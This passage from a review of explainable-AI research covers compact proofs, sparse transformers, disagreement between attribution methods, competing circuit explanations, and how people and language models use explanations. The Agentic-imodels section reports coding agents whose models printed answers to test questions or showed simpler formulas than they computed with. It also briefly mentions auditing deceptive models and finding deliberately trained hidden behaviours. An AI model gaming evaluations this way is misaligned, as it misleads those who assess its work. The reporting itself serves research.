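| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Checks combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Checks combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than 5 percentage points. The next makes it only another 16 times shorter but lowers the bound by another 25 points. Across all 102 types of proof that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds.

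They also found that a closer match between the explanation and the network led to a tighter bound for proofs of the same length, so the bound can serve as an imperfect measure of faithfulness. The last two rows of the table use the same networks and about the same number of operations, but one bound is twice as high as the other because its proof uses a better way to add up two quantities. A low bound may therefore mean that the explanation is unfaithful, or only that nobody has found a good way to prove things from it.

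The main obstacle to scaling to larger models is that small unexplained errors can add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless.

They also had to write their proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general method for deriving a proof from a *crosscoder*, an SAE that uses one set of features for several layers. The bounds are informative within some individual layers but still not for a whole model. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers added a penalty for this when training a crosscoder on a small story-writing model. The strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction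 accuracy, but raising it further to 80% increased the reconstruction error by about 20%.

### Training networks that are easier to explain

An alternative is to train the network so that its mechanisms are easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained at OpenAI on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model's computations easier to trace.

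The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that still performed well enough. They measured interpretability by the average number of connections in these circuits. At any level of performance on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary *dense* model that was equally good at predicting code.

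The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the quoted text. A different circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence for an explanation than the circuit's small size, although the team interpreted only three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple.

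When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. Increasing the model's size while keeping the same number of non-zero weights moved the Pareto front outwards, giving both smaller circuits and better predictions. A larger model allows more possible arrangements of the connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

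Interpretable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this size limit and the heavy computation needed for training as unsolved problems.

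A circuit's size is only a rough guide to how well people can understand a network, and Gao and colleagues found that some units in their circuits still mixed several concepts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides more direct evidence by examining weights one at a time. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models had their own explanation, a far larger share than in dense models.

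An explanation of a sparse model may not hold for the dense models that people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal from a double to a single quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models share some signals, but the dense model may use them in a more complicated way.

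## When several explanations fit equally well

The applicant refused by the invented bank could have got the loan by earning £45,000, by paying off their debts, or by having an income of £36,000 and debts of £4,000 (72 − 12 + 20 = 80). All three explanations are true, and the first two are equally short.

Ties between explanations arise in three ways. Several models can fit the same data, several methods can explain the same model, and several accounts of a network's inner workings can pass the same tests. The rival explanations are sometimes all true, but in other cases at most one of them can be.

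### Several models for the same data

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the name *Rashomon effect* for situations in which many different models predict about equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a man's death. Suppose everyone in the bank's data started their current job at 25. Replacing "4 × years in the job" with "4 × (age − 25)" would leave all their scores unchanged, so the bank could not tell from the data which model was better. But a 40-year-old who changed jobs a year ago would get 4 points from the first model and 60 from the second, and only the second model's explanation would include age.

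*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measures how much attributions vary between pairs of models that make the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of such pairs differed on at least one of their three most important features, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. In a dataset about income, a logistic regression and an XGBoost model made the same prediction for each of 200 people, but their top three features differed for 99.5% of them. When sex is in the top three for only one of the models, an auditor will raise a concern about that model but not the other.

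These explanations describe different models, so they do not contradict each other. A refused applicant needs the explanation of the model the lender used. The Rashomon effect matters more to a lender that has yet to choose a model, since the lender may be able to avoid using age or sex without losing accuracy. It also matters to an economist who wants to know whether age or job tenure affects repayment, because the economist cannot tell from either model.

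### Several methods for the same model

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared which features came top, in what order, and with which sign.

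Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The bank's refused applicant shows how the measures work, because at least three different attributions are correct for the same decision:

| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: contribution compared with the average applicant | −24 | −12 | −4 |
| B: contribution compared with zero | +60 | −30 | +20 |
| C: gradient (effect of one more unit) | +2 | −3 | +4 |

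| Measure | What it compares | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features in common | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share in common and in the same position | 1 | ⅓ |
| Sign agreement | share in common and with the same sign | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Rank correlation | order of the chosen features, from −1 to 1 | 1 | −1 |
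| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs in the same order | 1 | 0 |

Attributions A and C rank the features in opposite orders, although the model is a one-line formula and neither attribution contains a mistake. A divides the gap between this applicant and the average one among the features. C describes the effect of a small change in each feature, and its order depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in tens of thousands of pounds, income would move from last place to first.

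Krishna and colleagues then compared six popular methods on real models. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some of the defendants. Agreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and smoothed gradients, which scored single pixels.

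The pattern on tabular data suggests that much of this disagreement arises because the methods compute different things. Plain gradients agreed closely with smoothed gradients, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients are like C in the table, and integrated gradients are more like A or B.

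Krishna and colleagues studied how people deal with disagreement by showing 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of attributions for the COMPAS network and asking which they would rely on. People chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradients multiplied by the input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third concerned which attribution better fitted their intuition, and choosing that way favours plausibility over faithfulness.

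The paper reports that 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. That figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

More recently, Sarpong and Commey have tried to separate real disagreements from apparent ones. They recommend checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat missing features, and then measuring each method's approximation error. The methods disagree in substance only if all of these match. By this standard, A and C don't disagree in substance, because they measure different things.

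*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between methods to how they remove features and how they divide joint effects among features, and looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. For the lender that requires both a job and a guarantor, one such region is the applicants who have a guarantor. The decision for them depends only on the job, so removal effects and Shapley values both give the job a 1.

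Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), about models that detect floods in radar images, warns that methods can agree and all be wrong. It adds that a single method can give conflicting explanations under different settings.

### Counterfactuals that hide a bias

Watson and Floridi, in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. It refuses a poor black woman and tells her that the reason was her finances. That explanation is true and simple, but so is the explanation that she was refused because of her race. If all four combinations of race and wealth are equally common, "the bank lends to wealthy people" and "the bank lends to white people" each give the wrong result for a quarter of applicants. If relevance also counts, the explanation about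 race is better, because she could sue over her race but not over her finances. However, the bank chooses which explanation to give her.

Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, call a decision *overdetermined* when at least two different minimal changes would each reverse it. The owner of a biased model can then give a true explanation that leaves out the biased feature. For example, a bank might tell a woman earning €50,000 that she would have got the loan if she earned €100,000, without mentioning that a man earning €50,000 would have got it.

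Asher and colleagues therefore require a fair explanation to include a counterfactual for every prejudicial factor, as well as whatever the applicant needs to understand why the decision surprised her. This woman's bank would also have to give her the counterfactual about the man. The two counterfactuals are compatible, so the only drawback of giving both is a longer explanation. The rule is harder to enforce when the model has no input for sex but can infer it from a combination of other features, because someone must first discover that it can.

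### Two accounts of the same network

If you shuffle five cards twice, a single shuffle could have produced the same order. There are 120 possible shuffles, and researchers have trained small networks to take any two and output the single shuffle that combines them, an operation mathematicians call *group multiplication*. Two teams studied networks with the same design and reached different conclusions about how the networks do this.

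Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and picks the shuffle whose matrix best matches the product. Chughtai and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence:

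- Two patterns predicted by the account explained 84.8% of the variation in a network's output scores.
- The input and output weights looked like tables of the right matrices.
- They could extract the product matrix from the activity of the hidden neurons.
- Removing the parts that the account relies on ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, proposed that the neurons instead sort shuffles into groups called *cosets*, such as all the shuffles that move card 1 to place 5. Suppose a neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place where the first shuffle puts card 1, and subtracts the value of the place whose card the second shuffle moves to place 5. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0, and card 1 ends up in place 5. If the result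 isn't 0, card 1 ends up elsewhere. Testing all 25 combinations of card and place identifies the overall shuffle.

According to Stander and colleagues, most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest. They found no matrices in the weights, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They also ran a test that favoured their own account. The neurons output zero whenever their sum is negative, which makes some mismatches look like matches. When the researchers made the neurons output the sum's absolute value instead, the network's error fell, as the coset account predicts.

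Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare the explanations. They trained 100 networks and tried to turn each explanation into a quick proof of the networks' accuracy. For every network, the proof based on cosets guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%. The matrix explanation did not yield a useful guarantee either, because it leaves out how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

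Their own account combines the two. The matrices swap a small set of points among themselves, as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron swaps its corners, and each neuron depends on the positions of particular points. Such a neuron has both properties that the earlier teams had noticed. With this account, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. They could also explain why networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The more common kind can work with 5 points, which takes 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

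For about half of the networks, the new account's guarantee was also 0%. Wu and colleagues found on inspection that many of these networks did not fit the account. However, a low guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, and every network they examined had the coset property. They also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that could not work as the coset account describes and got broadly similar results, so passing those tests was only weak evidence for the coset account.

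Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this dispute to argue that researchers need criteria for choosing between inconsistent explanations. But the most progress came from finding a third explanation. The two teams' observations about single neurons were compatible, and the teams disagreed only about how the network uses those neurons.

Later work supports parts of both accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that "approximate cosets" unify several earlier explanations of how networks add numbers on a clock face, a simpler task of the same kind. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that training drives each neuron to use a single kind of matrix in a similar network whose neurons square their sums. Their proof explains one of the regularities that Chughtai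 and colleagues observed, but does not show that the network multiplies matrices as they proposed.

### Are mechanistic explanations unique?

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of mechanistic explanations likewise determine a unique explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

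The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. The researchers found 85 that, when run alone, gave the right answer on every test input. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a simple logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might carry it out. An algorithm passed if changing its intermediate values always had the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network. They tested only two of the 56 candidate algorithms, and both passed, with a total of 159 possible locations.

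Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

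These counts probably overstate the number of real contradictions. In the bank's small network, the debt unit passes as a circuit both with and without its backup. Many circuits can each be enough by themselves, and they contradict each other only if each is claimed to be the only one the network relies on. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would rule out some of the 85. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, though a network might contain two copies. The two different algorithms that both passed the intervention test are harder to dismiss.

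Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem. Doing so did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one extra neuron. They suggest combining several kinds of test, or using stricter tests that require an explanation to account for all of the network's activity and justify whatever it leaves out. They admit that large language models might not have the problem, but think anyone who believes this should show why.

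They also suggest no longer requiring a unique explanation and asking only for one that predicts and controls the network's behaviour. Researchers had used this defence before. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway and so give a false picture of how a network works. Defenders of the method they criticised replied, among other things, that its explanations were still good for prediction and control. That may be enough for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour on familiar inputs, but it is less reassuring for a safety auditor, because two mechanisms that agree on every tested input may behave differently on a new one.

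### Monism and pluralism

*Explanatory monism* is the view that every explanandum has exactly one true explanation, whoever is asking, while *explanatory pluralism* allows several. In a well-known example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson (1958), a doctor might explain a death in a road accident by multiple haemorrhage, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a defect in the brakes, and a town planner by tall shrubs at the bend.

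The example shows that different people need different explanations, but a monist can accept that. The four causes are compatible, so the monist can treat them as parts of one complete account of the accident. Levins's view that no model is best for every purpose is also compatible with monism if each model captures part of the truth. Monism is harder to defend when the reader and the question stay the same, as with the applicant who could equally well earn more or pay off a debt. A monist could reply that the bank's formula is the full explanation, which is a good answer if the formula fits on one line but not if it is a network with a billion parameters.

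Watson and Floridi similarly think it hardly matters whether there is one true explanation, as monism holds, because that explanation would usually be useless.

Watson and Floridi argue that some explanations can be better than others even when none is uniquely correct, because people's goals are subjective but how well an explanation serves those goals is not. In their "explanation game", once somebody has fixed the reader's purpose, beliefs, preferred level of detail and the other inputs, anyone can score the candidate explanations for accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Explanations at different levels of detail may not be comparable, but a reader can use several of them together.

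This rules out many bad explanations, but it does not rule out ties. Ranking explanations on each of three criteria does not produce one overall ranking, and two explanations can score the same on all three. The accuracy measure also depends only on how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs, so two accounts of a network's mechanism could both predict every output perfectly and count as equally accurate, even if one of them were false.

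### Compatible and contradictory explanations

Before choosing between two explanations, it helps to state each one in full and ask whether both could be true. Attributions A and B are compatible once their baselines are included, although they seem to contradict each other about income. Explanations at different levels are usually compatible too. For example, "The applicant scored 50 and needed 80" does not conflict with an account of the two units that produced the 50.

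If two explanations really contradict each other, they will often predict different results for some experiment. The invented bank's rule list and its formula give different answers about whether paying off the debt would help the applicant. Anyone with access to the model can test this by entering a debt of zero, so pluralism is no reason to keep both answers.

Sometimes no experiment can distinguish between two explanations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever makes a problem easier. Unlike the physical world, a neural network can be inspected completely, because engineers can read every number inside it. If two accounts agree about all those numbers and about the effect of every possible change to them, there is no hidden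 fact about the computation left to discover, and an engineer can choose the account that is easier to use. The rival explanations in Méloux and colleagues' experiments passed the same tests, but this is a much weaker condition and does not show that they are equivalent in this way.

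## How the best explanation depends on the reader, human or machine

Different readers may find different explanations easier to use, even when the explanations are equally accurate. A loan applicant may read a refusal letter once, an auditor may spend a month studying the model behind it, and a language model can take in a thousand rules in seconds. To find out which explanation suits each reader, researchers keep the model being explained fixed, vary the explanation, and measure how well the reader then performs a task.

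### What slows people down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines would suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and kept only those who passed the practice questions, fewer than 400. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation, or work out whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the answer.

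Some types of complexity slowed readers more than others. New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the reader had to work out first, added about 20 seconds to answers. Longer rules added about 10 seconds, and repeated terms added a few seconds at most. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination each time instead of defining a name for it and then using the name. Minimising description length would tend to favour the name, because it saves symbols whenever the combination recurs. A bank that defines "overextended" at the top of a letter may therefore make the letter shorter but slower to use.

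None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time. An applicant in a hurry might make mistakes instead. Participants took longer to answer questions about the effect of a change than to make simple predictions, and they got those questions wrong more often. A refused applicant most needs to answer questions of this kind, so the bank has a reason to state a counterfactual instead of leaving applicants to derive one from its rules.

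### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, with either two or eight features, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

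People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given an eight-feature model with a hidden formula, even though following the predictions would have made their estimates more accurate. Seeing the formula also made a large error harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see this formula corrected the price less than people who could not.

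The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. When they added a note pointing out apartments with odd combinations of rooms, the difference almost disappeared. People with the formula also corrected errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model. A lender whose staff review a model's decisions could try both remedies without changing the explanation.

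A meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, cited in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), found that adding explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions. This average could hide real gains on some tasks. Guo and colleagues re-analysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and found that highlighting the words that influenced the AI had raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words had raised it by 7 points, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with what the explanation contained. In a second study, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations made almost no difference, and they contained little useful information that people were not already using.

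People may also need practice with a new kind of explanation, but in most experiments participants have only a few minutes to get used to it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, includes ten studies in which people received feedback on their performance during the main task.

### Experts, novices and auditors

None of the experiments above gave the same explanations to both experts and novices, so they provide only indirect evidence about expertise. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants were laypeople, and those who saw all eight features with their weights were the worst at predicting the model's output. By contrast, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study in which 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by changing its training data, and did best when they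 saw both statistics about the data and explanations of the model. The task may explain this result just as well as their expertise does, because somebody repairing a model cannot know in advance which details will reveal the fault.

Novices who want to become experts may also benefit from more detail. *Beyond Scores* (2026) reports that trainee teachers who received the fullest explanations from an assessment tool reduced their errors the most, especially their large errors, although it calls this evidence preliminary.

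Auditors and everyday users also need different explanations. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models explain themselves in conversation and adapt to what the user already understands. They accept that this approach may sacrifice completeness, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes checks of models that might be deceptive. Someone learning a concept from a model can ask again if something is missing, but an auditor might never find out, because the only source would be the model under investigation.

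### Scoring explanations with machine readers

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure whether an explanation helps a machine. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations: How much do explanations from the teacher aid students?*, trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. The value of an explanation is:

value = student's accuracy with explanations − student's accuracy without them

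Accuracy here means agreement with the teacher. Suppose two students each learn from 500 of the invented bank's decisions, and only one also gets the feature attributions. If that student matches the bank's model on 84% of new applicants and the other on 78%, the attributions raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. Neither student sees explanations during the test, because an explanation could reveal the decision. Explanations based on *attention*, the weights that a language model gives to different words, helped the students most.

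*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a similar score to approximate how useful explanations are to people. Its student model has the same architecture as the model it imitates, so the score may be a poor guide to how useful an explanation would be to a person, such as a loan applicant.

Researchers use a different score for descriptions of single neurons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) outlines the procedure that OpenAI introduced in 2023:

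1. GPT-4 reads text excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A simulator reads the description and predicts the neuron's activity on each token of some text, from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 8 on "apple" and "pear", and 0 on "bread", "car" and "run". A simulator given the description "fruit" might predict 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 1 with the neuron's activity. Given "food", it might also predict 10 for "bread", which would lower the correlation to 0.67. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

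The same correlation is still used, for example in *NeuronScope* (2026), but it has several weaknesses. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices about how to produce and test the descriptions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of shortcuts in the test data that make the description unnecessary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a high score also doesn't show whether a description captures what a neuron responds to or something that merely occurs alongside it.

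### Language models that predict other models

A language model can also read an explanation of one answer and predict how the explained model will answer a similar question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

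Mayne and colleagues asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, then asked them about real cases that differed in one or two respects. Other models predicted the second set of answers, with and without seeing the first models' explanations of their original answers. The explanations gave the predictors a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, which is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that they closed. Raising accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, is a normalised gain of 30%. The models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than explanations by different models that had given the same answer.

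However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. This error rate might be acceptable to someone who wants a rough idea of a model's behaviour, but an auditor may be looking for exactly these cases.

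Subtracting the accuracy without explanations matters because predictors can do well by solving the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where the classifiers were wrong half the time. A predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored over 70% without seeing any explanation or any example of the classifier's behaviour, so they were often making the same mistakes as the classifier. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and another with words such as "professor", yet predictors scored 71.2% with either.

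Hiding the category names created a different problem. The best "explanation" then just revealed which name belonged to which hidden category. This helped predictors decode the labels but didn't describe how the classifier chose between them.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict a model's behaviour outside such artificial tasks. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two parameters were called "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The agent had to predict whether edits like this would change what a model did. It could read the conversation and use one of three tools: sparse autoencoders, models trained to answer questions about a network's activity, or *natural-language autoencoders*,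 which describe that activity in English.

None of the tools improved the agent's predictions, and this held for agents from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the English descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agent therefore had to guess the causes from nearby concepts, much as a person would.

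Similar tools had helped agents find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Running experiments on the model might have made the tools more useful, but Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents do this. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that tools can even make an AI investigator worse by distracting it. On one group of models, an agent with one such tool found hidden behaviours 5 percentage points less often than the default agent, and an agent with another did so 11 points less often. This looks like the problem people had with the apartment formula.

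### Whether machine readers still need simplicity

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the longest and most faithful explanation is not always the best one for a machine. They had coding agents repeatedly redesign predictive models to be accurate and easy for a language model to understand. To measure the second property, they printed each fitted model as text and asked GPT-4o questions about it, such as what the model would predict for a particular input. The score was the share of correct answers.

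The agents could print as much as they liked, but they often built in strict limits, such as a maximum number of features or a tree with two levels. Explainable boosting machines, whose printouts grow with the data, passed only 49% of the tests, while one of the new designs passed 69% with competitive accuracy. Data-analysis agents from several companies also scored 8% to 73% higher when they could use the new models, and the weakest agents gained the most.

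Some of the new designs gave up faithfulness for simplicity. One printed a single slope for each feature but made its predictions with more complicated curves, so even a machine reader got something like a surrogate. Others printed the answers to test questions, which Singh and colleagues caught by using 157 further questions that the coding agents had not seen. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one can probably handle longer printouts. Still, scores from GPT-5.4 correlated at 0.83 with those from GPT-4o, so the designs that suited the older model mostly suited the newer one too.

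The shortest sufficient explanation is not always best for a machine, though. In another of Guo and colleagues' experiments, a language model had to judge whether a second model had learned from toxic comments. The three most important sparse autoencoder features gave an ideal reader nearly all the useful information. The language model's accuracy rose by 2 points when it saw those three features and by 4 when it saw five. The last two features added almost no new information, but they still helped a reader that had not made full use of the first three.

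Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reader, one who has unlimited computing power and already knows how a model's input and output relate to the right decision, would gain nothing from an explanation. An explanation computed from the input and output cannot add any information about the right decision, so this reader could work out everything it might reveal. The proof does not cover an applicant who has never seen how the model behaves, since an explanation could teach them that. But it suggests that a machine with no need for simplicity would often not need an explanation either. If it had a copy of the model and unlimited time, it could run the model on every input.

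Real machines have limited memory, and adding more helps only a little. The least compressed explanation of a lender's model is a table of its decisions for every kind of applicant, which doubles in size with each extra yes-or-no fact about them. A machine with a trillion times as much memory as a person could therefore handle only about 40 more facts. The table would also have a blank row for each kind of applicant that nobody had tested, whereas a short rule covers those applicants too.

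### The same explanations for people and language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people and language models on the same kind of task. Each reader saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The 28 human volunteers saw only explanations from GPT-4, while the language models also saw explanations from two other models.

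| Reader | Average gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| People | 2 points (61.4% to 63.4%) |
| Stronger language model | about 15 points |
| Weaker language model | about 30 points |

People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, a much larger increase than in their accuracy. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly assumed it settled a follow-up question about police officers. The language models' gains may be partly an artefact of the scoring. On one type of question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than guessing. It could decline to guess, so explanations may have made it more willing to answer as well as better informed. In any case, a large gain for a language model would have poorly predicted the gain for people.

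Language models may be better at predicting which of several explanations will help people most. Kenny and colleagues gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies and compared how people and models ranked the types of explanation. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings. This is less impressive than it looks, because three of the studies had only three options, and a random ranking of three options has a 50% chance of correlating positively with the human one. When the task was to improve a medical model, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative correlations, although both matched the human ranking perfectly on two other tasks. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to narrow down the explanations before testing them on people, which seems reasonable.

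Training an explanation for a machine can also make it unreadable to people. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes a network's internal activity and another reconstructs the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a nonsensical description would score well if the second model could decode it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the developers need extra constraints to keep the descriptions in fluent English. Fluency may do little for a machine. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that quoting the most influential sentence from a text helped a language model predict another model's answer, while rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose added very little.

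### Proof checkers and mathematicians

A proof checker is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. To accept a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n², it needs the case n = 1, the identity n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², and a rule that extends the result from each number to the next. It rejects the proof if any step is missing. A person can see why the result is true from a picture of an n-by-n square of tiles that becomes the next larger square when you add an L-shaped strip of 2n + 1 tiles along two sides.

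The picture leaves out steps that the checker needs, while a person may read the formal proof and still wonder why the result holds. This difference is much larger for longer proofs. The brute-force proof of a small network's accuracy works well for a computer, but a person who read all its cases would learn nothing about how the network works.

People therefore still have work to do after a proof is correct. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the smallest total weight. AI had generated the main ideas, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them. A proof checker could take over the verification. Simplifying and clarifying the argument helps readers who want to understand why the algorithm works, and perhaps to use the idea on a different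 problem.

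## Treating explanation as a multi-objective problem

Different readers need different explanations of the same model, but a method that produces only one must fix in advance how much accuracy to give up for brevity. *Multi-objective optimisation* instead searches for all the Pareto-optimal explanations, so that each reader can choose among them.

### The formal problem

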